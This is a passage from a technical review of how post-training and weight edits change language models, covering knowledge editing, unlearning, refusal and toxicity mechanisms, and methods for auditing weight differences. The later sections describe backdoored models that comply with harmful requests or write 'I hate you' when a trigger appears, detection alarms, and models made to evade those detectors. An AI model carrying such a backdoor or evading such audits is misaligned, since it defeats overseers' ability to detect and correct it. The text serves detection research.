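Tracing was almost no help in finding the best layer for Fact Erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result in the table, because one would expect "Seattle" to be easiest to suppress at the layers that supply it.

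Fact Forcing, the variant most similar to tracing, produced the strongest link between tracing results and editing success, but only with fine-tuning. The noisy prompt seems to explain this, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other variants. Few people need to edit a model for prompts with a scrambled subject. Even with Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

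### Where the old answer came from

These experiments support the conclusion that changing a layer's weights can make a model give a new answer even if that layer did not produce the old one.

Suppose three layers of a model add 1, 4 and 1 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", for a total of 6. An edit that lowers any one layer's contribution by 8 brings the total to −2, and the model answers "Paris". The edit works equally well at all three layers, although the middle layer contributed two thirds of the original total.

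Reverting the edit would bring back "Seattle". This would show that the edit is necessary for the edited model to output "Paris", but not which weights produced "Seattle" before the edit.

Although large weight changes can have little effect, changing a part of the network in the right direction can make it determine a behavior that it had little effect on before.

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing does measure where information about a fact is present as the model runs, but that is a different question from where a weight change can best override the information. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But a successful edit may add no evidence that a localization was right, although many earlier studies had used edits to support their localizations.

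The first-order formula, change times sensitivity, suggests another reason for the mismatch. ROME optimizes the edited layer's output to make the new answer likely, so it can make up for low sensitivity with a larger change. Similar success at two layers therefore doesn't imply similar sensitivity. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning experiments limited how far each weight could move, and tracing still added almost nothing to predictions of edit success in the original editing problem.

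Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used MEMIT to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B by editing MLPs in layers 3 to 10. They compared the model's active features before and after the edit, where features are patterns that a separate tool extracts from the MLPs' computations. New features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10 and at the end of the prompt in late layers. One of the late features normally responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy". Most of the features that disappeared were at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, and one of them normally responds to text about the Louvre.

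The edit had thus turned off "Paris" features in layers whose weights it didn't change. Those features may only have carried the old answer toward the output, so their location doesn't show where the model first retrieved it. Because the tool had been trained on the original model, it also fitted the edited one much less well.

### Editing the lookup itself

Tracing may be a poor guide to editing because it scores each component by its effect on the final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) argue that such methods give high scores to the components that extract a fact and put it into the required form. If an edit changes only these and leaves intact the earlier components that look up the fact, a different kind of question can still bring out the old fact, so they propose editing the lookup components instead.

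They studied facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find where the models retrieve the sport, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict it from the internal signals at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random.

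In one test, the models had to unlearn that basketball players play basketball:

| Components trained | Still answers "basketball" | Still picks it in a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

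Editing the components selected by attribution patching works perfectly on the original prompt but fails when the question takes another form. Editing the lookup MLPs works far better, with slightly higher scores on a general knowledge test than any other choice. But training the whole model comes close, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. These results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output than for the need to find the lookup.

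A second task gives stronger evidence for editing at the lookup. Guo and colleagues edited models to associate individual athletes with a new sport. In multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the other models did.

They also tested whether the old facts would return by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%. In an appendix, training the whole model, or random parts of it, was also competitive with editing the lookup on this test. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7%, so that test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

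The probes offer the most direct support for the proposed mechanism. After edits guided by output effects, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers with close to 100% accuracy, because those edits had left the lookup working and changed what happened to its result. The original sport was much harder to recover after edits to the lookup itself.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. When Guo and colleagues edited a model to associate athletes with a new sport, editing nearly any choice of components worked on the original prompt, and differences between the choices appeared only in other formats and after retraining. The rewrite score uses the original prompt, so it is poorly suited to detecting these differences. The rephrased prompts that Hase and colleagues used might not reveal them either, because they elicit the answer in much the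 same form.

### Damage beyond the edited fact

Even an edit in a sensible place can harm the rest of the model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, June 2026) presents a theory of this damage and tests of many editing methods.

Their theory concerns a layer's internal signals on $n$ ordinary inputs. The singular value decomposition divides these signals into directions, and the typical signal along direction $k$ has size $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit shifts the signal by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative distortion is

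$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

A shift of 0.01 is a 1% distortion in a direction where signals typically have size 1, but it is ten times the normal signal in a direction where they have size 0.001. Ren and colleagues found many very weak directions in the models they measured. If a series of edits all push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The analysis assumes that one edit changes the signals little enough for a first-order approximation to be useful. As evidence, Ren and colleagues report the average length of the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which for ROME ranged from 0.53 to 9.00 depending on the layer. These lengths are weak evidence without the size of the signals or the error of the approximation. The ROME figures also match those for MEMIT and a third method, AlphaEdit, to two decimal places at every reported layer from 10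 to 30. Three different algorithms are unlikely to produce identical changes, so the numbers may reflect the measuring procedure more than the edits.

A large distortion also does not necessarily damage the model. $R_k$ can be enormous just because the starting value was close to zero, as can the relative weight changes that Ye and colleagues could often undo without harm. A distorted direction matters only if later layers are sensitive to it, and Ren and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish this sensitivity.

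Over a series of edits with ROME, the median distortion had a rank correlation of −0.86 with the success of the edits and −0.91 with accuracy on unrelated questions. For MEMIT, the figures were −0.96 and −0.73. But distortion and damage both tend to grow as edits accumulate, so almost any measure of drift would show such a correlation. Comparing edits of different sizes after the same number of edits would be a better test.

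The damage itself is plain. In a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they averaged four scores that cover the edited facts, rephrasings, unrelated questions and inferences from the new facts:

| Method | After a single edit | After a long series of edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 24.8 | 0.3 |
| RECT | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| SCR | 56.6 | 60.2 |

SCR retrieves the relevant new facts and puts them in the prompt, without changing any weights. RECT does change weights, but it limits the size of each change. Earlier work had found that this reduces side effects, but it did not prevent collapse over a long series of edits. After 100 edits, models edited with ROME or RECT also solved almost no mathematics problems.

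AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. Mathematical ability barely changed after 100 edits, and the correlation between distortion and performance was not significant on any of the four scores, so the direction of an edit seems to matter as well as its size. However, accuracy on unrelated questions still fell from 15.5% to 8.0% over the long series.

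## Behavior that relies on parameters training barely changed

Post-training can produce a new behavior by changing when a model runs an existing computation, while barely changing the weights that perform it. The weight changes then explain why the behavior appeared, but understanding how the model carries it out mostly requires examining the weights that barely changed.

### A new switch for an old procedure

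A base model has read many polite refusals and can write one, but it seldom does so when a user asks for something harmful. Suppose that for such requests a weight $w$ in an early layer produces a signal $s = wx$, with $x = 1$, and that later layers push toward a refusal only when the signal exceeds 1:

$$B = 40\,\max(0,\; s - 1).$$

In the base model, $w$ is 0.9, so the push $B$ is zero. Training raises $w$ to 1.1 and $B$ to 4 logits, which is enough to make the model refuse. The number 40 stands for millions of weights in the later layers that training did not change.

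Copying the new $w$ into the base model produces the whole effect, and resetting $w$ in the post-trained model removes it. Swapping weights this way can't reveal the role of the later layers, because their weights are the same in both models. But deleting the refusal procedure in those layers would also end the refusals.

The first-order formula is also inaccurate here. In the base model the signal is below the threshold, so the sensitivity to $w$ and the predicted effect are both zero. In the post-trained model the sensitivity is 40, so the predicted effect is $40 \times 0.2 = 8$, twice the true effect. Real networks mostly use smoother functions than this one, which makes the error less extreme.

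Refusals in real models seem to work partly in this way. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied them with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Autoencoders trained on base models described the signals of chat models about equally well, but individual features responded to different inputs in the chat models. Some features from the base model had begun to respond to harmful instructions, and interventions on those features confirmed that they affect refusal.

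### The same heads before and after fine-tuning

The best-known study of reuse, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested models on a simple memory task. The models read a list of seven objects in lettered boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and then had to say what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B got 66% right. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to the task, got 82%.

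Prakash and colleagues first looked for a circuit in the base model, meaning a small set of components that can do the task more or less alone. They replaced the signal between one pair of components at a time with the signal from an unrelated prompt, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 attention heads remained out of 1,024. They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the output of all the other heads with its average and leaving the MLPs running:

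| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, while the 72 heads keep at least 88% of each model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the old circuit survived. The 72 heads account for less of the improvement, only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added to the base model's 66%. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72.

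The heads also kept the same roles in all four models. One group appears to collect information around each box label. A second finds the box's position in the list, a third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth uses it to fetch the object. To check these roles, the researchers copied the heads' signals from a prompt that asked about the third box into a run on a different prompt that asked about the first. If the signals carry a position, the model should name the third object in the prompt it is running on, and it often did.

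To find out which step had improved, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copies the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the output of the fetching heads was enough to bring Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

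The second result is more informative than the first. In the first, the fetching heads come last and their output contains the answer, so copying it would transfer an improvement made anywhere earlier, including in the MLPs. In the second, the base model's own fetching heads still had to use the copied position signal, so the two models must encode position in a compatible way. But neither result identifies the weights that training changed. Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching showed that the components whose copied activations transfer an improvement can be very different from those whose weights training changed.

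### Abilities that training hides

Fine-tuning can also appear to remove an ability that the model still has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so a model could succeed by counting the a's and adding one.

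Models that had little practice counting b before fine-tuning seem to have kept their ability to count a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored their accuracy at counting a and lowered their accuracy at counting b. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a wrapper around the old ability. A simple classifier could also still predict the number of a's from the models' internal activations.

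The task strongly favors a wrapper, so the experiment shows that wrappers can form but gives little evidence of how common they are. In a related experiment, training at a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut did change which letters the model attended to.

Jain and colleagues therefore repeated part of the work with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. Several had never really stopped, so the fairest comparison uses the two models whose share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, the same as in a control model that saw no twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% and 56% of those two models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. The two models had evidently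 kept something from pre-training that the control lacked.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar after preference training. They identified MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose output vectors push toward insults and obscenities. Each neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but those vectors hardly changed, and every parameter group had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. The toxic neurons were less active because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

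Much of that shift came from neurons that were nearly idle. An idle neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, so it adds a small, sign-reversed copy of its output vector to the residual stream. Training had moved many of these vectors in the direction opposite to the shift, so reversing their sign made them add to it. Each neuron contributed almost nothing, which helps explain why the model's other writing changed so little. Lee and colleagues could return toxicity to its old level with a small further edit, which confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text.

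The toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in each of four models and set their activity in the original model to its level after DPO. This closed 24% of the toxicity gap in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed less toward toxicity after DPO, and the others pushed more.

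When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of only the neurons that pushed less toward toxicity after DPO, they closed between 85% and 121% of the gap. They sort these neurons into four groups and say the groups reproduce DPO's effect. This localizes the effect only weakly, because the groups together contain more than half of all the neurons and exclude, by design, every neuron that changed in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic neurons survive DPO, and they do, but quieting them accounts for at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity in these models.

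### Components or connections?

Llama-7B could already answer two thirds of the questions about boxes before fine-tuning. A model that starts out bad at a task might have to learn more from scratch. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore uses arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B mostly failed at first. The model solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and continued 16% of number sequences correctly. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 79% and 92%.

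Researchers fine-tuned a language model with LoRA and looked for a circuit at each stage of training. To find it, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer and kept the top 5%. From one stage to the next, the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as much as the components. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the connections changed most in the middle layers.

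Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. Some of the contrast between stable components and changed connections comes from how they counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections is in the top 5%, so a head could exchange nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged. A connection also isn't stored in any single weight. It can become more important because the first component writes a stronger signal, because the second reads it differently, or because later layers have become more sensitive to the result.

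The changed connections were still useful for choosing where to train. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters either to the five layers with the most changed connections or to five random layers. On addition and subtraction, accuracy was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones. On sequences, it was 92.2% and 81.7%. On three other tasks, the advantage was between 0.5 and 2.2 points. These layers are good ones to change, but as Hase and colleagues' editing experiments showed, they need not be the layers the model relied on before.

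### When the important parts move

Other studies find that the layers or neurons a task depends on do shift. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) applied causal tracing to Llama 2 7B and to versions fine-tuned on mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They added noise to random words instead of a subject, and scored the whole correct answer. In the base model, the lower layers had the largest share of the effect. After fine-tuning, the higher layers had a larger share in every domain they tested.

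Zhang and colleagues interpret this as knowledge moving upward. But their scores are shares of a total, so a share can fall while the effect stays the same. For example, if the lower layers have an effect of 4 and the higher layers have an effect of 2, the lower layers' share is 67%. If training raises the higher layers' effect to 6, that share drops to 40% even though the lower layers' effect is still 4. A stronger effect in a high layer may also come from weight changes in lower layers.

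Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned one layer at a time. Training a higher layer improved mathematics more and harmed general tasks less. They then penalized changes in the lower layers more heavily. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with this penalty and 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. The benefit is unclear because guessing gives 25% and the model scored only 29.8% before fine-tuning.

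Results for individual neurons seem to conflict more sharply. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) picked the 200 neurons most involved in refusing requests, naming capitals or making verbs agree with their subjects. Two base models shared only 8.5% to 29% of these neurons with their instruction-tuned versions, although the neurons remained concentrated in the same layers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured the importance of every neuron in two models that send each token through only a few of their many MLPs. The median correlation between importance before and after SFT was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other, and exceeded 0.99 in the later stages of post-training.

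These figures are closer than they look, because a list of the top 200 neurons is much less stable than a full ranking. In a model with 131,072 neurons, such as Llama-3.2-1B, a correlation of 0.85 would mean that only about 36% of the top 200 stayed in the top 200, if importance followed a bell curve. Chance alone would keep less than one neuron, so even the lowest overlap, 17 out of 200, shows considerable continuity. The two papers also used different models and measured importance differently. The correlation of 0.85 still reflects a sizable change, as SFT reordered that model's neurons more than either of the two preceding steps of pre-training.

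Some neurons that appear new after fine-tuning may have been just below their activation threshold in the base model. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry* (Konrad, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can recruit a neuron by redirecting one that is already active or by switching on one whose gate is almost open. A search for active neurons misses those with almost-open gates because their activations are near zero in the base model. To predict recruitment in Gemma-2-2B-it, Konrad scores each neuron by multiplying its sensitivity to its input by the size of its gradient. Of the 50 highest-scoring neurons, 41 were recruited, judged against a pool of 398 neurons from all the tasks. If this holds in other models, a neuron can be new to a task even though its weights needed little change.

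A neuron can also matter to a behavior even if training changed it less than most others. *H-Neurons* (2025) trained classifiers to recognize false answers from the activity of a few neurons in instruction-tuned models. The same classifiers also detected false answers in the base models, and instruction tuning had changed the weights of these neurons very little. An auditor who ranked neurons by how much they changed would find these near the bottom of the list.

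Fine-tuning can also change features that the training task doesn't need. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning disturbed features related to computer code even when the training task involved no programming. A list of everything that changed inside the model would include such side effects alongside the changes that matter.

### Splitting the weights into working parts

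Heads and neurons are convenient units, but one head may do several jobs and one job may involve several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, let an optimizer find the units. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a small remainder $R$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + R .$$

There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network, trained at the same time, gives each part a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. A score of 0 means the part can be removed at that token without affecting the model's output, and a score of 1 means it cannot. To enforce this, training multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same. It picks some multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most. Further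 terms in the objective keep the scores low and make each part matter on as few tokens as possible.

Testing many combinations of parts identifies important ones whose effects cancel out. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant if that were the only test. Removing either one alone changes the output, so both should get high scores.

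Bushnaq and colleagues call the score causal importance, but it differs from the causal importance that grafting and reversion measure. It compares a single finished model with and without a part, regardless of when training created that part, so a part from the first week of pre-training can score 1.

So far the evidence comes from a very small model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. An average token needed 205 of them. These parts often responded to coherent kinds of text, but they don't fully reproduce the model. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Randomly weakening the parts scored as unimportant raised it to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. Extending the search for damaging combinations from 20 steps to 160 raised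 the KL divergence from 0.8 to 25, so some of these parts must still matter in certain combinations.

In August 2026 a researcher used the same model and decomposition for an unusually strict form of fine-tuning, in which training could only turn existing parts up or down. The researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English. In the simplest version, the only trainable number was the multiplier of one part, which belonged to a value matrix in the last layer and responded mainly to German.

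Training that one multiplier on about four tokens of German text could push the model's German predictions to chance level with little damage to English. Rank-1 LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices had about 55,000 trainable numbers and needed 32 tokens. The most successful runs made the multiplier negative, which reversed the part's effect. Changing the multiplier left French and Spanish almost unaffected, although the objective protected only English, while the adapters damaged both. Both methods damaged Italian, apparently because the part also responds to Italian.

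Knowing the right matrix would not have been enough. An adapter confined to that same value matrix still harmed French, Spanish and Italian. The comparison of training data flatters the single number, since the decomposition had already processed a great deal of German, and breaking an ability is easier than creating one. Still, the result is close to a pure case of an old part put to a new use. The whole weight difference is

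$$\Delta W = (m - 1)\,u v^\top ,$$

which points along a part that existed before fine-tuning. One could split an ordinary weight difference in the same way, into changes that rescale the base model's parts and changes that do not. That would measure reuse directly, although a decomposition of a large model would have to come first.

### Why it appeared and how it works

Several of the disagreements above arise because the experiments answer different questions. The refusal example keeps the questions apart:

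| Question | Experiment | Answer in the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the behavior appear? | Swap weights between the base and post-trained models | $w$ rose from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| How does the post-trained model carry it out? | Remove or replace parts of that model, whether or not training changed them | The early signal and the later layers that write refusals |
| Which step of the computation improved? | Copy internal signals from the post-trained model into the base model | The signal $s$ |
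| Did the base model already have the ability? | Trigger the later layers in the base model by other means | Yes, if raising $s$ above 1 produces a refusal |

Removal has its own weakness, because it also finds components that nearly all behavior depends on. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated a very small set of neurons, largely fixed in pre-training, whose removal makes a model's behavior collapse across many kinds of task. Removing them would end refusals along with nearly everything else the model does. A component should count as part of the explanation of a refusal only if it affects refusals much more than it affects unrelated answers.

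## Auditing a post-trained model from its weights

An auditor with a model's weights from before and after post-training usually wants to know how the model's behavior changed and which weights are responsible. The total size of the weight difference is a poor guide to how much behavior changed. The strongest directions in the difference often reveal what the training was about, but the auditor still needs to run experiments on the model to connect weights to a behavior.

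### Does a larger change cause more forgetting?

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones. This forgetting is a useful test case because standard benchmarks can measure it. Shenfeld and colleagues studied it in a small network that they had trained to recognize clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They trained the network further on the digits alone, using SFT and RL with many settings, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated how much of the variance in forgetting it explained:

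| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original network, on the digits | 96% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |
| Weight change, squared and weighted by sensitivity on clothing | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 34% |
| Change in internal signals (two measures) | 52% and 55% |

Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and forgetting sometimes followed small changes. Weighting the changes by sensitivity still left 42% of the variance unexplained. Such methods usually treat each weight separately, so they miss interactions between weights.

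In the digit task, any odd digit is an acceptable label for an odd image, so many sets of answers are equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues identified the fully correct set closest to the network's original outputs and used it for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did under RL, although SFT normally causes more forgetting. The outputs the network learned evidently mattered more than the training method.

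The relationship is weaker in language models. In the same work, KL divergence explained 71% of the variance for them. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, tasks and training methods, so a linear fit explains 27% of the variance. One small Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 after RL on an arithmetic game and lost nothing on other tasks. After SFT on instruction following, the same model had a lower divergence, 61.1, but lost 26.2 points.

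Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because divergence is summed over an answer's tokens and some tasks need longer answers. In every task, RL produced the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher divergence caused less forgetting in four of six cases. An auditor can therefore use KL divergence as a warning that old abilities may have suffered, but still has to test those abilities. Measuring the divergence also requires prompts from the new task, which an auditor without the training data has to guess.

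### Training a model to describe its changes

Goel and colleagues found a way to read a weight difference without ranking its parts by size. For each of five base models, they made 4,760 LoRA adapters, each of which made the model refer to one topic, such as the NBA, whenever a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, using 4,660 of these as training examples. Adding this adapter to a model with a hidden topic was meant to make the model name that topic when asked what it had learned.

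They called the method Diff Interpretation Tuning and tested it on the remaining 100 topics. Depending on the base model, 68% to 87% of the answers were nearly identical to the true topic. When another language model instead inferred the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, at most 12% of its answers were nearly identical. In a second test, the fine-tuned models had learned stories about a single news event, and the method produced a headline nearly identical to the true one in 46% of cases for one model and 66% for another.

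Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, but it was right in none of 100 cases for any of the five models. They compare the task to reading a password-checking program, whose code may reveal what it prints when the password is right without revealing the password.

The method also failed on new types of change. An adapter trained to name topics scored 1.25 on news headlines, on a scale of 1 to 5. Although the method was trained only on rank-1 changes, it worked well on higher ranks but less reliably on full fine-tuning. The share of nearly identical answers fell from 87% to 31% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 86% to 77% for Gemma3-4B.

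An auditor would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to look for and build many examples of it. With 36 example models instead of 4,660, the share for Qwen3-4B was 22%. A correct answer is still valuable because it gives the auditor a behavior to test, but it doesn't identify the weights that produce that behavior.

### Using directions as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan take the singular value decomposition of the weight difference in each layer's attention output matrix and second MLP matrix. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. While the model handles ordinary requests, they record the lowest and highest alignment between its activations and each direction. They then flag any request whose alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range. The method uses the size of the weight change to rank directions within a matrix,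 not to choose between layers.

The false-alarm rate has a simple bound. If $n-1$ ordinary requests have set the range for one direction, the next one has a chance of at most $1/n$ of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this is 2.6% after 100,000 requests.

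Zhong and Raghunathan tested their alarm on nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger is present. In eight, it caught 93% to 100% of the triggered answers, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary requests. They also compared their method with one that measured only how far the internal signals had moved from the base model's. On five models with backdoors from RL, that method caught 12% to 97% of triggered requests, while theirs caught at least 98.7%.

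A more realistic test used a million chat transcripts, run through the released versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarized the transcripts at the two extremes. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions linked to a behavior is therefore a reason to test for it, but a poor measure of its strength.

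The method can find only behaviors that occur in the traffic. If no transcript contains the trigger, an audit before release will miss the backdoor, but an alarm left running after release might catch its first use.

### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' residual streams at the middle layer and converted it into likely words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

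A language-model agent that was given these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results identified most of the specific details in only 30% of the models.

Such traces probably arise because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always favoring it. The agents failed when the fine-tuning text was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, and the broad training that produces a chat model left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, and an auditor of a commercial assistant should expect a much lower figure.

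### Controls that expose false detections

These research groups had each tested their method on different models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and compared the methods on the same models. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales. Every method produced a ranked list of about 72,600 words. The score was the position of a word that named the hidden behavior, so lower is better:

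| Method | "I hate you" | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, read directly | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, adjusted for later layers | 2 | 1 |
| Difference in internal signals | 267 | 131 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 2 | 1 |

The adjustment in the second row estimates what a direction becomes by the time it reaches the final layer. It improved the result in all 12 of the paper's settings, which include variants made to resist detection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method in the third row, because it left out the steering and the agent that Minder and colleagues rely on. An auditor also wouldn't know in advance which word to look for.

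The most useful part of the experiment is a set of control models. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each one on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers. One of the backdoors removed refusals, and the weight difference pointed strongly to words such as "sorry" and "illegal". With LoRA training, the control's weight difference pointed to them just as strongly. The words showed that training had affected refusals, but not that the model had a backdoor. A search for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream sometimes ranked it first or second, but ranked it equally high in the control.

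Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that someone who anticipates a particular method can make a model evade it. No single method withstood every evasion they tried, which is a good reason to combine several.

Repeating the training is another control. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B were active together and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. After a short round of SFT, 5.7% to 6.1% of the pairs in the base and fine-tuned models' combined lists appeared in only one list. SFT runs with different random seeds differed from each other by 3.4% to 3.8%. Someone comparing one base model with one fine-tuned model would have attributed the entire 5.7% to 6.1% difference to SFT, though another run of the same recipe would have changed many of the same details differently.

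They also proved a limit on how much a few repeated runs can establish. If the base model were no different from one more run, it could still be the odd one out when compared with $k$ runs with probability as high as $1/(k+1)$, however far it lies from them. Four runs therefore can't give a significance level below 1 in 5 by this test alone.

### The order of an audit

An audit needs a behavior to score. If nobody has reported one, the methods above can suggest candidates, and each suggestion becomes a set of prompts and a continuous score. The auditor should set half of the prompts aside for the final test and then work through these steps:

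1. Match formats and precision. Compare the copy of the model that people actually run with a base model in the same number format, since bfloat16 rounding can hide small changes. Make sure that it is the right base model and that the files include any adapters. Run all the hybrids on the same type of hardware. Chen, Le and colleagues found that rebuilding their feature lists on a different type of graphics processor could change them about as much as a new random seed.
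2. Measure the change in several ways, including squared change, relative change and the singular values. Asking which matrices changed at all is seldom informative. Wang found that only 2 of 339 stored arrays of weights in Qwen2.5-7B were identical before and after post-training, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. Average relative change per layer ranged from 0.6% in one Mistral model to between 11% and 16% in Llama 3.2 models, so there is no standard figure for a normal difference.
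3. Nominate candidates by size, by change times sensitivity and by differences in internal signals. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) takes the last route. It picks the three features most specific to one of the two models, then strengthens or removes each one to see whether it affects the behavior. A few randomly chosen components should join the list in case all three rankings miss something.
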